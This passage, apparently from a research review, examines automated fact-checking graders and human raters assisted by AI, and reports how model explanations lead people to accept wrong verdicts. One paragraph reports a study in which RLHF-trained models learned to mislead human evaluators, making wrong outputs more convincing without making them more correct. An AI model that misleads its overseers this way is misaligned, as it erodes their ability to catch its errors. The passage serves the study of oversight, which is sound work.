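Claimify also puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". This seems useful for people who review a rater's work, because they can see which words the model added. Discarding sentences is riskier, because a reader who isn't told might assume that those sentences had passed. Claimify discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model.

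Better claims didn't change the verdicts much. Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether restoring a claim's missing context would change the outcome of a Google-based check or the relevance of its evidence. Claimify's claims passed this test 80.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for SAFE's. The difference was statistically significant but small, and Metropolitansky and Larson had designed Claimify themselves.

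### Evidence that a search doesn't turn up

Song and colleagues also had people label 320 claims using only what the rater would see, which was the titles, links and short snippets from up to ten Google results. They found 176 claims supported, 135 inconclusive and only nine contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims under "unsupported". In this sample, about 94% of the "unsupported" labels would mean that the search results were inconclusive. Anyone who reads the label as "false" will distrust many claims that could well be true.

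The researchers looked at 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to see which failed. Those that passed tended to sound like an encyclopedia. One claim, "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era", failed because no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Opening the pages behind the snippets, or using better search queries, might have shown whether the claim was true.

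Other claims, such as "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", can't be confirmed without weighing evidence from many documents. Splitting a claim doesn't always help either. One answer claimed that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A rater can confirm the win and the reputation separately and still have no evidence that the win contributed to the reputation.

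Snippets can also make a rater look more reliable than it is. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), VeriScore agreed with human annotators on 69% of claims about scientific topics. The annotators had mainly used VeriScore's search snippets, and the paper warns that the agreement may partly reflect this shared evidence. Misleading snippets could have led both to the same wrong verdict. In the SAFE comparison, by contrast, different sources probably lowered agreement.

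### AI annotators with web search and code execution

Companies that train models increasingly ask a model, called an AI annotator, to choose the better of two answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether outside checks improve these choices. They built a fact-checking tool based on SAFE and two tools that run code, one for programming and one for mathematics. A model first decides which tools suit the answers. If none do, an ordinary annotator chooses between the answers.

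For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each LongFact question, and the researchers planted errors in one of them. The annotator was right if it preferred the unaltered answer. For the programming test, each pair contained a correct solution to a competition problem and a failed attempt by GPT-4, and the annotator had to prefer the correct solution.

| Task | Annotator | Right without tools | Right with tools |
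|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | Detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

Search added 18 points in the first row, but the detailed prompt produced most of that gain without search. The prompt includes an instruction to write an answer before comparing the other two. With that prompt, search added only two points. Three non-experts were right 76.83% of the time when they picked an answer, and called 18% of the pairs a tie. If a tie counts as half right, their score is about 72%. As in other tests with planted errors, natural errors might be harder to catch.

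Tools helped much more with hard programming problems. Without them, the annotators did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's broken code. In mathematics, the detailed prompt alone beat every version with tools on hard word problems, but the versions with tools did better on a second set of problems. On easy programming tasks, where annotators based on GPT-4-class models already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Tools also helped with short factual answers and simple mathematics. On general chat and safety questions, which the tools weren't designed for, accuracy fell by less than two points at worst.

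The gap between programming and facts probably has the same cause as with CriticGPT, since running code can expose a mistake outright. Findeis and colleagues note that for facts, their system relies on the model to judge the search results. In 18 of the 30 failures they examined, the annotator chose wrongly both with and without tools, and in nine it picked the wrong tool.

### How OpenAI validated its factuality graders

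AI labs now use raters like these to report how often their own models are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes a grader with web access that looked for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

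This is much the same argument that Wei and colleagues made for SAFE, with a similar agreement rate and less detail. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people checked, who those people were, what they could search or how many disagreements it inspected. The people saw only claims the grader had extracted, so they couldn't identify any it had missed.

The 25% disagreement is larger than any of the error rates OpenAI measured with the grader. A chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for GPT-5's thinking model, 9.6% for its faster model, 12.7% for the older o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. If people had checked a random sample of 100 GPT-4o claims, the grader would have flagged about 13, so people could have accepted a claim the grader flagged in at most 13 of the 25 disagreements. In the other 12 or more, people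 must have rejected a claim the grader accepted. Either people wrongly rejected many claims, the grader missed many errors, or the sample contained far more errors than usual. The order of the models could still be right if the grader's mistakes affected them all about equally, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

Automated graders can also be more lenient than people. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether cited sources fully supported a model's claims. When they disagreed with the AI judge, the AI was more lenient 85% of the time. Agreement on full support reached 75%, the same figure as OpenAI's, only after the team excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

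OpenAI used a second grader, its o3 model, for questions from LongFact and FActScore. It listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each as true, false or unsure. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the error rates of five models range from 0.6% to 5.7%. In 2023, the human raters found that Wikipedia failed to support more than 40% of ChatGPT's biographical facts. Models have surely improved, but part of the drop must come from searching the whole web and from counting false claims instead of unsupported ones. The card doesn't report how often humans agreed with this grader, and o3 was also one of the five models graded.

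## Model explanations compared with source passages

A rater like SAFE labels each claim, and a person then has to accept or reject the label. To help them decide, the system can give the model's reasoning or show the source passages. An explanation is much shorter, but if the model misread the sources, the person sees only the misreading. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, compared these kinds of help directly. Both found that explanations saved time but left people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

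### Claims written to fool people

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 crowdworkers and asked each to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The participants worked in five groups of 16, and each group had different help:

- No help, only the claim.
- Passages, meaning the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each.
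- An explanation, in which ChatGPT said in a short paragraph whether the claim was true and why.
- Contrastive explanations, a pair of paragraphs in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and that it was false.
- Passages together with the single explanation, which cited them.

The ChatGPT model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It received the same ten paragraphs before writing its explanations, so the study compares two ways of presenting the same evidence. The model's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

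The claims came from a game that Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues built to collect statements that are hard to check (*Fool Me Twice*, 2021). Google employees wrote true or false claims based on a Wikipedia page, and other players had to spot the false claim in a pair. These players could win up to 120 points, but lost some as time passed and more each time they asked for evidence. The writers collected the lost points, but only if the other player eventually chose correctly. The writers' best strategy was therefore to write claims that players could settle with evidence but not without it.

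The game also highlighted words that would help a search system find the evidence, so that writers could avoid them. One player wrote that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts" and then went to New York "to be submerged in soil". Si and colleagues used only claims that required at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. Errors in a chatbot's answer are not usually designed to fool anyone, so people might find them easier or harder to catch than errors in these claims.

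### What people did when the model was wrong

People checking claims without help were right 59% of the time, not far above chance. Source passages raised this to 73% and model explanations to 74%, a difference that could easily be noise. People took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with passages but only 1.01 minutes with explanations, so explanations look like the better choice on these averages.

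The results change when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict. The table includes people who never saw that explanation, because their results show how hard each set of claims was.

| Help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
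| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

(The last two overall figures are calculated from the other columns, using the model's 78% accuracy.)

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation gave the wrong answer 65% of the time, which is worse than chance. Unaided people were also wrong on 51% of these claims, so the explanations probably account for only about 14 of the 65 percentage points. This estimate is rough because each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations.

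Passages didn't help much on these claims either, raising accuracy by only five points over no help. Their main advantage was that they didn't push people towards the wrong answer.

People with explanations scored 74% and the model alone scored 78%, so there was no complementarity. Participants would have done slightly better, on average, if they had copied every one of the model's verdicts.

The participants' comments suggest why they accepted so many wrong verdicts. They often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Some said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that people who evaluated model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Participants in the 2023 study spent about as long on wrong explanations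 as on right ones, which suggests the wrong ones didn't usually make them suspicious.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled the claim about Hughes false, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

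People also rejected correct explanations, most often because they relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One participant had toured Alcatraz and thought they remembered hearing that well-behaved inmates could play in a music room there. ChatGPT correctly labeled the claim false, but the participant trusted their memory instead.

### How accurate the model has to be

Whether explanations or passages are better overall depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of claims for which its verdict is right, the figures from Si and colleagues give these expected accuracies:

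*Explanations* = 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

*Passages* = 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

Compared with passages, explanations raise people's accuracy by 8 points when the model is right and lower it by 19 points when it is wrong. People would therefore do equally well with either if the model were right about 70% of the time (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08)). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so its explanations did at least as well as passages. If the model were right 95% of the time and nothing else changed, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages.

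However, a model that was right 95% of the time would also be far more accurate alone than people with either kind of help. On the same figures, people with explanations are more accurate than the model only if *p* is below about 73%. Explanations are therefore the most accurate option only when *p* is between 70% and 73%. People do best with passages below that range and by copying the model's verdict above it.

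The groups were too small for this band to be precise. The eight-point gain has a standard error of about five points, and changing the gain by that much in either direction gives a break-even point anywhere from 59% to 86%. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally and leaves out the minute and a half that explanations saved on each claim.

### Better models and harder errors

A more serious problem is that the 87% and the 35% will probably change as models improve. Many of GPT-3.5's mistakes were noticeable because it contradicted itself. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot. If people caught only 10% of them and the other figures didn't change, the break-even point would rise from 70% to about 85%.

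Other changes could lower it. People might accept more correct verdicts if the explanations were clearer. The claims a strong model still gets wrong might also be hard to settle from passages, in which case the 54% would fall too. We can't tell from the 2023 data which effect would be larger.

Some evidence suggests that training can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. People given a few minutes to judge each output approved wrong ones more often after the models had been trained this way. The false positive rate rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The models had not become better at either task. The study shows that outputs can become more convincing without becoming more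 correct, but not that more accurate models are also more misleading.

Whether readers notice an error also depends on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers noticed contradictions and invented facts in chains of model reasoning much more often than omissions. If newer models mostly stop contradicting themselves but still leave out inconvenient facts, people may catch a smaller share of their errors than they did in 2023. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people are becoming the "weak link" in oversight as model outputs grow longer and more complex.

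The same model could also be above the break-even point for claims in English and below it for claims in other languages, and its users might not know. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 checked claims better than GPT-3.5, but that accuracy varied substantially between languages.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce over-reliance. In the first, ChatGPT argued both sides, so people had to compare the arguments instead of copying a single verdict.

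Contrastive explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the original explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the original explanation was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Accuracy with contrastive explanations was six points lower than with passages on the first set of claims in the table and two points higher on the second, and neither result is evidence of an improvement.

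The reason seems to be that people still had only ChatGPT's account of the evidence. In 41.8% of their comments, participants said they chose the side that seemed more convincing. One thought the supporting argument "seems like it's trying too hard to make the claim true". Choosing this way works if the model argues badly for the wrong side, as it did against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. That argument counted proposed missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

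ChatGPT could make a wrong argument sound reasonable. It argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. Its argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Most readers couldn't tell which rank was right, but a passage listing the managers' wins would have settled it.

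In another 26.9% of comments, participants said that both sides had led to the same answer. A false claim mentioned "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, and both paragraphs acknowledged that there was more than one, although the supporting paragraph began by calling the claim true. Sometimes ChatGPT ignored the instruction and gave the same verdict twice. These failures were useful, because they showed that the model had no good case for one side. A model that was better at following instructions might remove this clue. (A later section covers oversight studies in which people also read arguments for both answers.)

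### Passages and an explanation together

The second remedy was to show the passages and the explanation side by side. This seems like an improvement because people could use the explanation as a summary and check it against the sources.

When the model was right about a claim, people given both passages and explanations did as well as people given only explanations. When it was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, eight points better than people with only explanations but 11 points worse than people with only passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with only passages. Si and colleagues concluded that the combination had no benefit over passages alone.

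The table implies an overall accuracy of about 77% when people had both the passages and the explanation. This is higher than for passages alone, but with 16 people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a real gain of this size. The study does suggest that adding the explanation did not make people faster and may have made them more likely to accept the model's errors, even with the evidence in front of them.

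Most people in this group said they based their judgements on the passages. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they cited information from the passages 63.5% of the time and a contradiction in the explanation 15.9% of the time. But passages take effort to interpret, and people also made mistakes when the model was right. In these cases, they most often misread the evidence (38.1%) or thought there wasn't enough of it (28.6%). For a false claim that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, ChatGPT listed nine tours and said the evidence didn't support the claim. One participant saw only a couple of tours in the articles, had to guess, and marked the claim as true.

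The search system also missed some evidence. The ten paragraphs it retrieved contained all the evidence needed to check 81.5% of claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 80.4% of those claims, but for only 67.6% of the others. People in every group that received help were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

But the model had all the evidence for most of the claims it got wrong, about 32 of 44 judging by the percentages. A careful reader of the passages therefore had enough information to correct those verdicts.

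### When the evidence is one click away

A later experiment found less harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, along with a certainty score and two boxes that opened the evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

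The model was wrong about half of the claims. People accepted its wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. The explanations pointed to particular lines in the evidence, and Warren and colleagues suggest this may have made flaws easier to notice.

But everyone in this study saw a verdict, so the study tests the effect of adding an explanation to one, not whether people would do better with evidence alone. The explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% did, compared with 57% of those who had the verdict explained and 55% of those who had the uncertainty explained.

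How much people rely on a model may also depend on the task. In early sessions, Warren and colleagues asked testers whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The testers often read the evidence and ignored the model's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit, partly to make people pay more attention to the model. An ordinary reader with a short deadline may be closer to the second situation.

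In contrast to the 2023 results, *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, reports that people with a language model were more accurate than people with web search at every level of education, and that people with both were the most accurate. It suggests that the model gave clearer guidance than "fragmented web content". The 2023 study gave people the passages, so they didn't have to search for them. Explanations might compare much better when people have to find the evidence themselves. Averages like these don't show how often people followed the model when it was wrong.

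### Checking answers against an article

The second direct comparison, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, covers the case where the reader already has the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a table of facts about three news articles on endangered animals and asked people to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. The entries covered the location of the research, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

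The 162 participants were members of the public in the United States, with 54 in each of three groups. One group had the whole article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had an explanation from GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The same model had written the answers. One of the researchers judged all of them to be right, so the researchers also asked the model for plausible but wrong answers. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong.

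| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the differences in acceptance were. A perfect checker would have accepted 70% of the answers, because 70% were right, but people with explanations accepted far more. The last two rows are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They imply that people with explanations missed well over half of the errors, while people with passages missed about one in five.

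By the same figures, the break-even point between explanations and passages is about 74%, close to the 70% from the 2023 study. The tasks were very different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

People with explanations were also as confident in their judgements as everyone else, averaging 4.2 out of 5. All three groups judged answers of the same quality, but people with explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the whole article and 4.3 for people with passages. The explanations seem to have made the answers look better, even though people didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted their sources.

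The result has a large caveat, because most of the explanations were not the independent checks that participants believed they were. The researchers told participants that a "different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the model that had written the answers also wrote the explanations, and it was prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Some explanations still disputed wrong answers, and the researchers kept these, but most defended the answer.

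This makes the study a better guide to models that defend their own answers than to models that check them. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT could label a claim false, and people still followed it when it was wrong. The prompt therefore probably doesn't fully explain the over-reliance, but it may have increased it.

A drawback of passages was that people who saw them accepted too few answers and rejected roughly one correct answer in six. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough information to confirm it. This under-reliance would matter in a task where someone has to redo every rejected entry.

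### Simple and complex answers

The results varied by type of answer. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups for the location and the technology, which were usually short, single facts, such as a place in Scotland or the use of camera traps. A reader can reject "Alberta, Canada" after seeing almost any paragraph of an article about Scotland.

The other three entries were lists or summaries that drew on more of the article. According to one correct answer, feeding predators cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version instead gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Both versions sound like real findings, so a reader has to check the numbers in the article.

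On these complex answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The increase in acceptance caused by explanations also came mostly from complex answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted the easy answer to avoid the work of checking it. They treat this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only nine complex answers from three articles.

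For fact-checking long text, this is more worrying than the overall averages. Explanations would save the most work on the claims that are hardest to check, and people in this study also relied on explanations most for those claims.

### Single claims and long answers

In both studies, passages and explanations led to similar overall accuracy, but people worked faster with explanations and caught more of the model's errors with passages. The studies used different models, sources and kinds of claim, which makes the shared findings more convincing. But both relied on crowdworkers with little at stake, and professional checkers might be less willing to accept an explanation.

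Participants in the 2023 study judged one claim at a time, and those in the 2026 study judged short entries in a table. Neither group had to check a long answer, decide which statements needed checking, keep track of context across paragraphs, or search the web when the supplied evidence was not enough.

Long answers could make it harder to choose between passages and explanations. At the speeds from 2023, checking the eight claims about the Tarnholt Bridge would take about 20 minutes with passages and eight with explanations. A reader who gives up after three claims would leave five unchecked, so readers using passages might catch fewer errors in practice. But a reader who has just seen five correct explanations may stop looking closely at the sixth. Google DeepMind's experiments came somewhat closer to this situation, because raters judged sentences within full answers and some raters had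 evidence-only assistance.

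## Google DeepMind's experiments with assisted raters

When a model is accurate enough for its explanations to help people, they usually do even better by copying its verdicts. When it is less accurate, its explanations tend to mislead them. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a model label the sentences it could classify with high confidence and asking people only about the rest. They then tested nine ways of helping people with those harder sentences.

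In a 2024 post about the project, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call the division of work "hybridization" and the help "rater assistance". Researchers had studied each many times, but rarely together. The combination matters because help that works on an average sentence might not work on sentences that are difficult for a model.

### The sentences and the AI rater

The 1,918 sentences came from the Gemini app's replies to real users when it was still called Bard. The team used single sentences because good gold labels were easier to collect for them than for whole answers. Specially trained raters supplied those labels. The participants in the experiments were crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, whom the team had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They took a short tutorial, passed a quiz and could search the web.

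Bridgers (2024), in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, calls this a "sandwich", in which the AI is a better fact-checker than the crowdworkers but a worse one than experts. The experts' labels show whether the crowdworkers and the AI can do better together than either does alone.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, which the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It works much like SAFE. The paper illustrates its steps with a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C:

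1. The model splits the sentence into claims. One is that strawberries are a source of vitamin C, and the other is that they provide a significant part of the recommended daily amount.
2. It searches the web until it has enough information to judge each claim, getting about five results per query.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations. One says that adults need 40 mg a day, and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
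4. It explains whether each claim is accurate and cites the quotations.
5. It labels the whole sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

The model did this 50 times for each sentence. A program removed the attempts that broke the format rules, which left about 33 on average. The most common label among these became the AI's verdict, and the share of attempts with that label became its confidence. If 19 of 33 attempts produced the label "inaccurate", for example, the verdict would be "inaccurate" with 58% confidence. Because the model only ever gave two labels, its confidence couldn't fall below 50%.

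Agreement of this kind measures how consistent a model is, so if every attempt relied on the same mistaken web page, the model would be wrong with 100% confidence. On these sentences, however, the AI's accuracy rose fairly steadily with its confidence, and the rest of the study depends on that relationship.

### Sending people the least certain sentences

In the first wave of the study, 475 crowdworkers rated all 1,918 sentences without help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was better than both, at 87.7%.

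Confidence-based routing sets a threshold, accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above it, and uses the people's majority vote otherwise. The resulting accuracy is

*AI's overall accuracy + s × (H − A)*

where *s* is the share of sentences that go to people, *H* is how often people are right on those sentences and *A* is how often the AI is. Routing therefore helps only if people beat the AI on the sentences they receive. It doesn't matter if they are worse on all the others.

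Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people.

| | 280 least certain sentences | Other 1,638 sentences (calculated) | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| People's majority vote | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 71.3% | 92.4% | 89.3% |

The gain was 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, and was statistically significant. It amounts to roughly 30 more correctly labeled sentences. Both people and the AI did worse on the uncertain sentences, but people's accuracy fell by only 11 points, while the AI's fell by 32.

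Routing can't fix the mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. By the same figures, the AI mislabelled about 236 sentences, and about 125 of them were above the confidence threshold, so the AI's label would be used whatever people thought. Even if people had labelled all 280 of their sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Reducing errors further would require sending people more sentences, but the AI is already more accurate than people on most of those.

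### Nine kinds of help

For the second wave, the team divided the crowdworkers into ten separate groups. One group had no help from the AI, and each of the others saw a different part of its output:

- One group saw only the AI's search queries and results, with links and short snippets.
- Another saw the search results together with the quotations that the AI had selected. This is evidence-only assistance.
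- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Four of the combinations included a verdict and two did not.
- The last group saw a debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate.

For the strawberry sentence, people with evidence-only assistance would see the two figures, 40 mg and 58.8 mg, and have to decide for themselves what they implied. People with the full output would also see a statement that multiple sources confirmed the claim, a verdict of "accurate" beside each claim, and the AI's confidence of 95%.

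The participants rated every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, but the main results cover the same 280 sentences as before. These results are based on individual ratings because the groups were too small for useful majority votes.

| Help | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
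| Debate | 64.9% |

Only the search results with quotations made people significantly more accurate than they were with no help. Search results alone made almost no difference, perhaps because people could already search for themselves. The AI seems to have helped by picking out a few relevant lines. People also scored slightly higher with the other five combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence than with no help, but those differences could easily have been noise.

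The paper gives two figures for unassisted raters, 67.3% in the text and 69.3% in a chart caption. The text is probably right, because the results for sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong average out to about 67.4%. If the caption were right, the gain from evidence would be four points instead of six.

The gain's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, was 0.023. But testing nine kinds of help gave nine chances for one to look good by luck, which makes the gain less certain. The simplest correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.21. Evidence also significantly outperformed only two of the other eight kinds of help, debate and a verdict shown with a confidence score.

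The scoring could also have contributed. People could answer "Can't confidently assess", which counted as wrong, whereas the AI always chose a label. If quotations made people more willing to choose one, their accuracy would rise even without better judgement, because a guess between two labels is often right.

### Results when the AI was right and wrong

In her 2024 talk, before the team had results to share, Bridgers warned that AI help could raise people's average accuracy while making them worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. The second wave shows this pattern clearly.

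| Help | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

(The match between the 71.3% here and the majority vote in the first wave is a coincidence.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the gains slightly outweighed the losses, and most of the harm is not visible in the average.

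Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance in three groups. Two saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, one with its confidence and one without, and the third saw only the overall verdict and the confidence. When the AI was wrong, neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict significantly reduced accuracy. This suggests that people are most easily misled when a verdict comes with something that seems to support it. However, accuracy was also numerically lower in the groups without significant harm, so these kinds of help may have had effects too small for the study to detect.

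The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of quotations. The p-value for the harm was below 0.001 in both groups, so the result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the evidence can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the strawberry example, one quotation gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh strawberries, but the AI's reasoning includes only the figure of 58.8 mg. The verdict may still be right, but a rater would have to read the quotations to see that the amount varies a lot.

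The split by verdict is crude for the same reason. A sentence counts as one the AI got wrong if the AI's final label was wrong, even if all the evidence it found was accurate and useful. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of over-reliance would account for whether each piece of information shown to people was correct.

The quotations are also not neutral, because the AI had to cite every one in its reasoning, and people saw an output that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, they were reading passages that the AI had used to support the wrong answer. Reassuringly, this didn't lower their accuracy, though being able to look at other search results may have protected them.

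Crowdworkers seem to value evidence too. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with verdicts and explanations, participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI's advice was correct and whether or not they had seen an explanation.

### Why routing changes which help is best

These figures allow the same break-even calculation as in the study by Si and colleagues. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. The two kinds of help would therefore do equally well if the AI were right about 73% of the time (19 / (19 + 7)). If it were right less often, people would do better with quotations alone.

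This is close to the 70% and 74% implied by the two studies of explanations, although the tasks, models and participants differed. The estimates are all rough, but they suggest that the trade-off isn't limited to one experiment.

The AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that routing sent to people, well below the break-even point. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so verdicts and reasoning might have looked more helpful than quotations if people had rated everything. The results support this, since some of the more leading kinds of help beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone did even better there, so there was no reason to have people rate those sentences.

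Jain and colleagues also tried giving people different kinds of help at different levels of confidence. This was no more accurate than using one kind of help throughout, probably for the same reason.

When people with AI help rated every sentence, they were more accurate than people without it, but not more accurate than the AI. In this study, help produced complementarity only when combined with routing.

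### Debate and bonus pay

People who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest figure in the second wave, though not significantly lower than without help. They showed no over-reliance on the AI when its verdict was wrong and no gain when it was right, which may be because they ignored the debate.

This was a weak version of debate. It had only one turn, so neither side could respond to the other. The team had not trained the model to argue for an assigned side, and instead took the best-scoring output for each label from the 50 attempts. People also had to read twice as much text as with the next longest kind of help. The result is poor evidence against debate in general, but it shows that putting two fact-checks side by side isn't enough.

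The team also tested whether people would be less likely to accept the AI's mistakes if they had more to gain from being right. Earlier research had found that higher stakes reduced over-reliance. In new groups, participants received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

| Help | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
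| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither change was significant, and a bonus didn't significantly change the accuracy of people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts either. The bonus seemed to help unassisted people on the sentences that the AI got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. This was barely significant (p = 0.049), but it suggests that they tried harder.

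Despite putting in extra effort, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong than unassisted people who were offered the same bonus. They may have checked carefully and found the AI's argument convincing. If so, carelessness would be only part of the problem, and paying raters more wouldn't solve it.

The 80% target may have been too high to motivate everyone, because the average rater fell well short of it on the hardest sentences. The assisted groups also did their bonus ratings a week after the unassisted group, so conditions might have differed slightly.

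When raters were offered a bonus, evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate than no help (72.4% against 68.9%). The 3.5-point difference could still be real, but the result was an early sign that evidence might help raters less when they were already performing better.

### How routing reached 91.3%

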